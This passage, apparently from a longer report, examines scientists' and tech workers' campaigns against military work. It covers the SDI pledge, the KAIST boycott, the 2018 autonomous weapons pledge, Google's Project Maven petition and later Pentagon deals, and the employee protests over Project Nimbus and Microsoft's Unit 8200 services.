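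Others disputed this at once. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of notes apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is a fair point about programs, but a proof can show only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a complete specification for Soviet decoys they had never seen.

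Simon Worden, a special assistant to the head of SDI, gave a better answer when he complained that physicists wrongly believed the aim was a "perfect defense". A shield that only has to make an attacker unsure of success can tolerate some faults. Physicists drew the same distinction in a random survey of 549 members of the American Physical Society. Two-thirds thought it improbable that SDI could protect the whole population, but more thought it likely than unlikely that a defence could protect targets such as missile silos. Parnas had refuted Reagan's promise more thoroughly than he had refuted the limited defence that the programme's officials were prepared to accept.

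Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group founded by computer scientists in the early 1980s out of concern about nuclear war, made the same case as Parnas. Within a month of Parnas's resignation, McCarthy treated the claim that nobody could debug SDI as a joint position of Parnas and CPSR in his notes. CPSR's support meant the argument no longer depended on one consultant's reputation. In *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985), computer scientists at Berkeley also refused to take SDI money.

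Parnas's resignation was a precise and public refusal, but it cost him only a consultant's fee, and the office could replace him. It was persuasive because of his essays, which any programmer could read and check.

### What Congress did with the budget

SDI's budget grew throughout the boycott, though by less than Reagan wanted. The amounts below come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*.

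| Fiscal year | Requested, $ billion | Appropriated, $ billion | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% |

Congress had already cut the SDI request for fiscal 1985 by more than a fifth when that year began in October 1984, months before anyone signed the pledge, so the pledge did not start the cuts. They were deepest for 1987 and 1988, after the boycott had become national news, but by then the technical case against SDI had also grown stronger. A report by two senators found that any near-term defence would stop at most 16% of Soviet warheads. The American Physical Society concluded in April 1987 that it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could work. In *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, Scribner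 linked Congress's reluctance to the programme's declining technical credibility and to anger that the administration had reinterpreted the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The SDI office gave conflicting accounts of the boycott's effect. In October 1987 a spokesman said that it had had "absolutely no impact". About a year earlier the head of the programme, General James Abrahamson, had said that the opponents' signature campaign was "having a lot of impact", and that he would very much have liked to have many of the signers on his side. A congressional aide who worked on SDI told Nadis that it was impossible to separate the boycott from the stream of critical reports, but that "it all adds up".

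I think the technical criticism did more than the pledge. It gave members of Congress a reason to cut the budget even if they did not share the physicists' politics, and it applied to the 98% of the contract money that universities never received. The pledge probably helped mainly by showing that the critics spoke for much of their profession. In the same random survey, physicists favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%, so a campaign purely against research would have had weak support among them. Many signers must have objected mainly to lending their names to the programme.

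Neither kind of opposition stopped work on SDI. Annual spending almost tripled between 1985 and 1990, and the total had passed $30 billion by 1993, when the Secretary of Defense announced the "end of the Star Wars era", according to GAO. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. In Britain, where hundreds of scientists had made a similar pledge, 23 academic institutions nevertheless shared 41 SDI contracts worth over $10.7 million, according to Hansard (1992), the parliamentary record.

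Biologists copied the idea in late 1987 with a vaguer pledge not to engage "knowingly" in research or teaching that would further the development of chemical and biological warfare agents. The same vaccine research can serve defence or attack, so an honest signer might not know whether a project broke the pledge. King (1988), an MIT biologist who helped start the pledge, also describes how easily concern about funding can reverse a refusal. MIT's biology department voted against asking the Navy to fund a new teaching programme. At a second meeting the chairman warned that refusing would hurt the department's budget, and the faculty voted to ask.

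### The boycott of KAIST

In April 2018, about 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university. They feared that a KAIST research centre and the arms company Hanwha Systems were developing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. Belfield recounts that the signers promised to end all collaboration with any part of the university. Within days, KAIST assured them that it would not work on such weapons, and the boycott ended.

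The signers had leverage over KAIST because a research university depends on foreign co-authors, visitors and conference invitations, although Hanwha's weapons projects could go ahead without their help. The boycott covered every department, so it also gave KAIST's biologists and mathematicians a reason to complain to the university's president about a defence centre they had nothing to do with. Each signer gave up little, and anyone could have checked whether they kept the promise by looking for new joint papers.

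The demand from the researchers boycotting KAIST was also easy to meet. KAIST only had to say it would not do something it denied planning, and it could keep both the centre and its partner. The SDI pledge, by contrast, could succeed completely only if Congress abandoned the president's favourite defence programme.

That makes it hard to say what changed in the research. Belfield records KAIST's statement but no project that ended, and the boycott gave the signers no right to inspect the centre. If KAIST had never meant to build autonomous weapons, the statement changed nothing in the laboratory, though it would make a later change of mind more embarrassing. If KAIST had meant to build them, Hanwha could have continued with its own engineers. The boycott demonstrably achieved a statement, which is the lowest step on the five-step scale of success. The signers would have learned more if they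 had demanded a published list of the centre's projects, though KAIST might have taken longer to agree to that.

### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

AI researchers first asked governments to act. A July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons had 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers when Belfield counted them, but it committed the signers to nothing. In the summer of 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, circulated a pledge whose signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.

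DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, and so did its founders, including Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, and Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist. Other signatories included Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean and Jay Yagnik, two senior people at Google. If a pledge is credible when the people needed for the work sign it, few pledges have been stronger. A military can find another consultant or campus laboratory, but very few people can lead the development of a frontier model.

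The promise was weaker in other respects. These signers gave up almost nothing by making it in 2018, because Google was already retreating from Project Maven and had just published its own principles against weapons work. The promise was also less precise than the SDI pledge, which was defined by the source of funding. Most people would agree on what it means to participate in developing a weapon, but "support" could cover anything from writing targeting software to selling email service to a military.

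The ambiguity began to matter in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over the deal, argued that the honest options for signers who had stayed were to explain publicly how staying was consistent with the pledge, say they no longer held to it, or quit.

Signers who stayed have a reasonable defence. Gemini is a general-purpose model that also summarises documents and writes code, and Google does not support a weapon merely by supplying a model that someone may later use to build it, or by signing a contract that fails to prevent that use. Otherwise, the makers of the Pentagon's processors and office software would be supporting every weapon in its arsenal, and hardly anyone in the technology industry could keep the pledge. Google also withdrew from bidding for a drone contract,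 which suggests that it still turns down some work that is obviously connected with weapons. Finally, a signer who resigns loses any say over the next contract.

Turner replied that the buyer's intentions matter. The Pentagon wants AI for autonomous weapons, Google gave up its power to restrict lawful uses, and the signers continue to improve the product. In Turner's view, people who helped build Gemini under a contract that keeps them from knowing how the customer uses it cannot cite that ignorance as an excuse. On whether the signers could influence later contracts, Turner pointed out that their presence had produced no binding restrictions in this one.

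The comparison with processors seems to me the strongest part of the defence, but it does not quite fit. A chip maker sells a finished product, whereas Google also agreed to help adjust the model's safety filters at the government's request. Loosening a filter so that the model would help select targets would be support in the ordinary sense. Nobody outside the classified network can say whether this has happened. No public evidence shows that Gemini controls any weapon, so it would be wrong to say that the signers have broken their promise, though nobody, including the signers, can demonstrate that they have kept it.

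Dean did more than most of the other signers, including signing the court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had organised a petition urging him to oppose the deal, but Dean was still at Google when it signed the contract. He left in August 2026, a little over three months later, which brought him into line with the pledge, though no public evidence shows that the contract caused him to leave. Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who said that "management has lost its moral compass".

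A more exact pledge would have avoided much of this argument. For example, a researcher could pledge to resign within 90 days if their employer sells a model to any military without a binding ban on its use in autonomous weapons. Colleagues could then check the contract for the ban, and assume there was none if the employer refused to show it to them. Such a pledge would also be much harder to sign, and fewer Google executives might have signed it.

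## The Google petition against Project Maven and how long its gains lasted

In spring 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract their company had taken on months earlier without telling them. Most signers of that year's weapons pledge, by contrast, had never done the kind of work it covered. The Google employees won a concession in about three months, and enough time has passed to see how much of it lasted.

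### What Google did for the Pentagon

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones collected far more video than its analysts could watch. The software used computer vision, the branch of machine learning that recognises things in images, to identify vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. Conger and Cameron, whose article *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* first made Google's role public, reported that the software could also follow people as they entered and left a place.

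The early software worked badly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, recounts that special forces in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong. The military still spread the software to over 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan.

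Google described its role as minor. It told reporters that it supplied TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images, and that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". Internal documents show closer involvement. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a Google team visited an Air Force drone base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and Google engineers kept refining it with the military. Since TensorFlow was free, the Pentagon was paying for the engineers' work, which helps explain why their objections carried weight.

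Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Aileen Black of the defence sales team had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept treated the $250 million as revenue for Google, but Black's wording fits the programme's total budget better, and some of that would have gone to other contractors. If Google had kept its initial share of 50% to 60%, it would have earned $125 million to $150 million a year.

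Even that was small for a company whose parent, Alphabet, took in about $111 billion in 2017. Maven mattered more as a way into the Pentagon's cloud business, where one contract, JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure), was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Black wrote that Maven was "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

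### The petition and the resignations

Google had taken care to keep the work quiet. Its contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, and neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Employees found out in late February 2018, when someone shared information about the project on an internal mailing list. Gizmodo published the story in March.

Employees disagreed from the start. Some were outraged, while others thought the project raised ethical questions the company needed to work through. Greene defended Maven at a staff meeting and later hosted debates with speakers on both sides, as Gizmodo (2018) reported. Some opponents argued that people, not algorithms, should do work that could lead to a killing, and some wanted Google out of military work altogether. The company replied that the technology would save lives and spare people tedious work. One engineer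 who had opposed the project told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus answers that software can spot civilians whom human analysts miss. That is true, but software with Maven's error rate then could also have pointed analysts at the wrong people.

The petition to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked Google to cancel Project Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

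Accounts of the petition give either 3,000 or 4,000 signatures, depending on which count they use. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported more than 3,100 on 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers, in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. By mid-May the total was close to 4,000, still under 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees. Many later histories, including Belfield's, use the April figure. The 2026 letter against classified work drew about a quarter as many signatures as the May total, or a third as many as the April figure.

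About a dozen employees resigned, and many wrote down their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. Several complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. One realised they could no longer recommend Google to anyone else, and wondered why they were still there. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) put the number in the "dozens", but Gizmodo's lower figure is more reliable because its reporters had spoken to several of the people leaving.

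Outside Google, the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, started a petition in April that extended the demand to IBM and Amazon. Some 400 academics and researchers also published an open letter urging Google to leave Maven and commit to not turning its technology into weapons, according to a ZDNet report quoted by MacDailyNews (2018). Google hired these academics' students and published papers with some of them, so it had reason to care about their opinion, much as KAIST did.

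None of this seemed to be working in mid-May. Google was still defending Maven and had not released the ethics policy it had promised staff within weeks.

### Why Google gave way

On 1 June Greene told cloud employees at a weekly meeting that Google would not seek another contract when the current one expired in 2019. According to people who were there, she said the backlash had been "terrible for the company" and that Google took on the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces the report.

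"Terrible for the company" could mean bad press, unhappy staff or both. Emails from September 2017 show that managers worried about the press from the beginning. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the contract was "red meat to the media" and urged them to protect the favourable image the company had built around "Humanistic AI". Black expected the news to leak and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms. In the passages The Intercept published, nobody mentioned that Google's own engineers might object.

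Those emails came out on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. One day is too short to explain the decision, but Google would have known the story was coming when reporters asked for comment. The emails also undercut what Greene had told staff about the contract's size, so she faced both more bad publicity and employees with a new reason to distrust their managers.

It is harder to tell how much managers feared losing staff, because the leaked emails predate the resignations. The dozen people who resigned were a tiny share of 85,000 employees, but the dozens of senior engineers who signed the petition could have done real damage if they had resigned too.

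Google had a reason to keep Maven because it could lead to future contracts. William Fitzgerald, a former member of Google's policy team, recalled years of intense pressure on the company to win military work, Business Standard reported. In 2017 Patrick Shanahan, then the deputy defence secretary, visited Google's cloud headquarters while staff there were building the infrastructure for top-secret projects. Google's managers gave up a promising route to business they wanted, so they must have thought the harm from the dispute outweighed the $15 million contract and the follow-up work it might bring. The government had not threatened to punish Google for leaving, though it would punish Anthropic eight years later.

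The employees deserve most of the credit for the decision. Insiders exposed the contract, the revolt kept it in the news, and Greene named the backlash as the reason. They probably succeeded mainly because of the publicity, and partly because more of them might have resigned.

Google's past practice also helped the petitioners. Google had set up an ethics committee after buying the AI company DeepMind in 2014. BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* reports that it pulled a robotics company it owned out of a Pentagon competition and cut some of the defence contracts of Skybox, a satellite company it had bought. Maven was a recent departure from that caution, so the petitioners were asking Google to return to something like its earlier practice, which is easier to win than a new restriction.

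The petitioners did not get the cancellation they had asked for. Google worked on Maven for another nine months, until the contract ran out in March 2019.

### What the AI Principles allowed

Google answered the demand for a policy in June 2018 with its AI Principles. They listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

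- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

In the same document, Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

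This was much narrower than a ban on "warfare technology", and the principles might not even have ruled out Maven. The software's immediate purpose was to label objects in video, which Google had insisted all along was not an offensive use. An opponent could reply that finding people for a drone operator directly facilitates injury. The principles left Google to decide such questions case by case.

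Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had helped write the academics' letter, called the weapons clause "really strong" but thought the surveillance clause left too much room for interpretation. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked, according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*.

Google also committed to considering whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or a custom one. The distinction is reasonable, because a company has more responsibility for a custom targeting system than for a spreadsheet. But it also made general-purpose products easier to approve, regardless of how the customer meant to use them, and within a few years Google's most important AI product was a general-purpose model.

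### The withdrawal from JEDI

On 8 October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. Belfield lists this among the results of employee organising, and Google's statement partly supports that. Google said first that it "couldn't be assured" the work would fit its AI Principles, and second that parts of the contract went beyond its government security certifications, as Fox Business reported in *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*.

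The second reason was a serious obstacle because Google had a provisional certification for data at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft held higher clearances, according to Firstpost. Google also objected that the Pentagon wanted a single supplier. In a statement quoted in Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*, Google said it would have offered "a compelling solution for portions" of the contract if several companies could have shared it.

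That offer makes it unlikely that principle alone kept Google out. The company was likely to lose the competition, and citing its new ethics policy made it look better than admitting that it lacked the clearances. Employees may still have contributed indirectly to its withdrawal. Black's emails tied the faster certification to Maven, so Google may have lost the help it needed to compete when it gave up Maven. No published evidence establishes whether it did.

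Within two days Black, by then an executive director at Google, told a trade publication that the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to several cloud providers (Edwards, 2018). The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft in 2019 and cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon. In December 2022 it split a successor contract among four companies, including Google.

### Where the Maven work went

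The project continued with little visible interruption after Google left. In an email to staff obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, a senior vice president, said that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review, which the company had created after the protest, had approved the arrangement. Google could therefore keep selling computing power to the project its employees had opposed, although its engineers would no longer work on it.

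Kraus recounts that the Maven team also kept using Google's software after the contract ended, with a different company maintaining it. The team stopped using it in early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work, by which time the military had found other suppliers.

Several other companies joined the project or expanded their part in it:

- ECS Federal, the intermediary for Google's contract, received three of the four contracts that Project Maven issued between September 2018 and February 2020, according to an inspector general's report summarised by Tech Inquiry.
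- Anduril, the defence company founded by Palmer Luckey, had won Maven work by March 2019, as Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019) reported.
- Microsoft and Amazon stepped in when Google left, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*, although Black's emails show that Amazon was already handling some of the computing in 2017.
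- Palantir was working on the project by December 2019, according to a Business Insider report cited by The Next Web (2019).

Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, questions the common claim that Palantir replaced Google, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing. Google and Palantir also did different jobs. Google worked on software that recognised objects in drone video. Palantir built the platform on which officers see those detections alongside maps, intelligence reports and available weapons, and it had begun work on a prototype in 2018. One member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life" when its Pentagon business seemed to be winding down.

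That platform, the Maven Smart System, is now one of the US military's most important pieces of software. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officers used it to find possible targets for Ukrainian forces and passed along as many as 267 in a day. During exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war team that had relied on more than 2,000, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 2026 the military used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

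The programme's budget is classified, but some figures are public. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the system reportedly had over 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 users a year later, relying on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related targeting network for fiscal 2027. Black's forecast of $250 million a year may have been too low.

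One former member of the Maven team believes that the protest slowed the project and that people died as a result. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. The military had not used Maven in the strike, and the team member argued that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the technology. Kraus's own account makes a long delay seem unlikely, since the military kept Google's algorithms and had other contractors. But Google might have built better software than its successors did, and nobody can measure how much its engineers would have contributed.

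### How Google's commitments weakened

Google never promised to avoid military work. In the same 2019 email, Walker wrote that Google was still exploring defence work in areas the principles allowed. Poulson later found a small Google contract to sell AI for processing aerial imagery to the Pentagon and the Army National Guard. This was the kind of analysis that had caused the 2018 revolt, although the records do not show a battlefield use and the same technology can help find people after a flood.

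The written ban lasted until 4 February 2025. All four exclusions were still on Google's website on 30 January, according to Jewish World Review. Google removed them when James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge, announced new principles.

In Google's *Responsible AI*, the two executives gave several reasons for the change. AI had become a general-purpose technology, as common as mobile phones. Governments and international bodies had published standards that companies could follow. Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and democracies ought to lead, with companies and governments working together to support national security. The first two are reasons to update a nearly seven-year-old document. Only the third is a reason to drop a ban on weapons, and it would have applied equally well to Maven. The executives did not argue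 that AI had become safe enough to use in weapons.

Google still promises to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, to check that a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks, and to consider whether the work is custom-made or general-purpose. In 2018 the company applied the benefit-risk test to technology that might cause overall harm, and had a separate ban on weapons. Since 2025 a weapons project can pass if Google judges that the benefits are large enough.

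The review may still stop some projects. Google reportedly withdrew from a Pentagon drone competition in 2026, though a company can also leave a competition for commercial reasons, as with JEDI. The review did not prevent the classified Gemini deal that April.

No outsider could enforce the original promise. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), members of Congress told Pichai they were concerned about the change, but they had no law to cite against it. The table shows how long each of the main changes lasted.

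| Change at Google | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Maven contract of its own | March 2019 | No known return by December 2026 | 7 years 9 months so far |
| Published ban on AI for weapons and abusive surveillance | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| No part in the Pentagon's main cloud contract | October 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 2 months |

On the five-step scale, the campaign won a statement and a written policy in June 2018 and a change of practice in March 2019, but never a binding contract or law. The end of Google's Maven contract comes close to the fifth step because it lasted through a change of leadership in the cloud business and held even as the programme became very lucrative. The weapons ban falls short of that step because Google dropped it when it had a good commercial reason to do so.

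Even Google's absence from Maven may not last. Maven's language model has so far been Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon is trying to replace. CSIS names Google among the companies that have agreed to provide models for classified networks, but it was unclear which companies' models, if any, Palantir would make available in Maven.

### Delay or lesson

On the more favourable reading, a few thousand employees kept one of the world's strongest AI companies out of much military work for years, even though its managers and the Pentagon both wanted the company to do it. Belfield judged in 2020 that the AI community had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the military and technology companies. The pause did happen, and several years without targeting software were a substantial gain for employees who did not want to work on it themselves, regardless of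 what Palantir did in the meantime.

The less favourable reading is that Google learned from the employees' victory how to avoid another defeat. Nolan reported that the company afterwards restricted the internal channels staff had used to organise. The government also became more guarded. Black had warned in 2017 that freedom-of-information requests might expose Google's role, and soon after the controversy the Pentagon exempted the project from them. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

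However, Google had already hidden its role in Maven behind ECS Federal before any employee objected. The later change was in how easily staff could respond once a secret came out. Opposition did continue. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts.

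The lessons of 2018 also don't explain why Google wanted military work again. Microsoft and Amazon never lost a comparable fight with their employees, and by May 2026 they had accepted much the same terms from the Pentagon. Without the Maven protest, Google would probably have accepted such terms too, perhaps several years sooner.

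## Dismissals, unions and labour law in disputes over cloud contracts

About 20,000 Google employees, roughly a fifth of the workforce, walked out of offices around the world on 1 November 2018, five months after the company announced it would not renew Maven. Less than 5% had signed the Maven petition. The walkout followed a New York Times report that Google paid Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, $90 million when he left after an allegation of sexual misconduct that the company found credible. Rubin denied the allegation. Within a week Google stopped forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration, and in 2019 it extended the change to other disputes with staff. It did not agree to put an employee representative on the board.

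In April 2019 two organisers of the walkout said Google had retaliated against them. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said she had learned two months after the walkout that Google planned to demote her. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group, said Google had told her to give up her outside work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating. Both women had left the company by the end of July.

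Google also made it harder for staff to organise and to find out about contracts. In August 2019 it published guidelines that discouraged political arguments at work. In October employees discovered a browser tool that would flag any calendar event with more than 100 participants. They suspected Google of looking for organisers, while Google said it wanted to reduce calendar spam. In November it switched from weekly to monthly all-staff meetings, where employees had questioned executives about Maven.

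Later that month Google dismissed four activists for searching for and sharing documents outside the scope of their jobs. They replied that reading colleagues' documents had always been normal at Google. Some of them had been campaigning against the company's work for the US border agency. A labour-court judge later quoted a Google lawyer's description of Project Vivian, an internal programme whose aims included convincing employees "that unions suck".

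Each measure made employees less likely to learn of a contract or know how many colleagues objected to it. Companies can achieve much the same effect by saying very little. After Google signed its classified Pentagon deal in 2026, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the closest thing to a reply staff had received was a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Microsoft went further in May 2025, when employees found that it was blocking internal emails containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza". The company said it was trying to reduce mass political emails to people who had not asked for them.

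### Project Nimbus and the April 2024 dismissals

In 2021 the Israeli government chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to its ministries and other public bodies. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) explains that both companies agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government and security data out of reach of foreign regulators. According to Biddle, Nimbus supplies advanced AI tools to Israel's military and its leading arms manufacturers. Google has said that the contract is not aimed at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services".

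That October more than 90 Google employees and more than 300 at Amazon published an anonymous letter against the deal. The letter grew into a campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, which combined employees with outside activist groups and won no concessions from management for more than two years. In March 2024 a Google Cloud engineer interrupted a speech by the head of Google Israel at a New York conference, and Google dismissed the engineer. On 12 April TIME reported on a draft contract under which Google would bill Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting.

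Four days later employees occupied a common area in Google's New York office and the office of Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, in Sunnyvale, California. They stayed for most of the day, until police arrested nine people for trespassing. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more than 20 others the following week, about 50 in total. Organisers said some of those dismissed had only stopped to talk to the protesters. Google said it had confirmed that every one was personally involved in disruptive activity.

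Some of the dismissed workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise. They argued that Google had punished them for acting together over their working conditions. More than two and a half years later, no order to reinstate them appears to have been published.

Project Nimbus continues. Israeli defence units have moved large parts of their computing to Amazon and Google since their dispute with Microsoft, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes cited by The Decoder. The dismissals seem to have deterred similar protests, as Google has not had a sit-in on that scale since, but opposition continued in safer forms through later petitions and the DeepMind union drive.

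### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2024 Microsoft employees began a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service. They wanted Microsoft to end all its business with the Israeli military. That October the company dismissed two employees who had organised a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary event, accusing the company of "using AI for genocide". Microsoft dismissed Aboussad and a fellow protester, Vaniya Agrawal, according to Neowin's *Microsoft cuts cloud services to Israeli Defence Ministry unit following surveillance review*. Another engineer, Joe Lopez, lost his job after interrupting the chief executive's speech at a conference in May.

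By then the campaign had obtained a review. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) acknowledged the concerns of employees and the public and said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees. Microsoft said the review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

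On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day on Azure. Intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes. According to The Decoder, leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

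Protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters the following week, and police arrested 18 people there. On 26 August seven people got into the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, and streamed the protest live on Twitch. Only two still worked for Microsoft. Three others, including Agrawal and Lopez, were former employees, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft уволила двух сотрудников за «захват» офиса президента компании* (2025). Microsoft had removed the former employees' access to its systems and colleagues, but it could no longer dismiss them. It dismissed the two current employees for serious breaches of company policy, along with two more over the encampment.

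On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. The Guardian called this the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

#### Who decided the outcome

Hossam Nasr, one of the two employees Microsoft dismissed over the vigil, called the decision "validation that direct action works, that escalation works", according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). The dates do not support this very well, because Microsoft had announced the second review before the encampment and the sit-in. Those protests can't have caused the review, though they may have influenced what Microsoft did with the findings.

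The terms of service cannot explain the timing, because they already banned mass surveillance in May, when Microsoft found nothing wrong. Smith wrote that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company "could not access" because of its privacy commitments to customers, and thanked the newspaper for its reporting (Microsoft). The journalists' evidence therefore probably prompted Microsoft to act. The terms let it do so by enforcing a rule that the customer had already accepted, without conceding anything to the protesters.

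Employees may have contributed more as sources than as protesters. The reporting drew on leaked internal documents, which presumably came from someone with access to Microsoft's systems. Journalists may also have learned from the protests that people inside the company were worth approaching. Neither effect would appear in Smith's memo, which does not mention the protests.

Microsoft also had legal reasons to act. Much of the data was stored in the Netherlands and some in Ireland, and Globes reported that a breach of Microsoft's terms could expose the company to legal and regulatory risk in Europe. Microsoft's leadership later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had told headquarters enough about what the ministry was doing. The head of the subsidiary left in May 2026, and Microsoft temporarily placed the subsidiary under its French division.

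The published evidence of a breach is less complete than either side's account suggests. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that, according to The Guardian's sources, Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service. Publicly, Microsoft has said only that it found evidence supporting "elements" of the story. It relied on its own financial records, documents and messages, and did not look at the stored data. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms, and that Covington's factual findings did not change afterwards.

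#### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of The Guardian's first story and about seven weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services, GeekWire reported. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions, according to CBS News.

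Many outlets repeated the claim that there was a plan to move the recordings to Amazon, but they all relied on the same report. Microsoft's summary also mentions a planned move to a competitor, but it cites only "public reporting", so it does not independently confirm the claim. The sources described a plan, and nobody has publicly shown that the recordings reached Amazon.

Microsoft's decision deprived Unit 8200 of the company's storage and AI services, but not of its archive, wherever that went. Moving a system that also transcribed and translated calls must have taken some work. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and language translation. Globes reported that the ministry wanted to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software.

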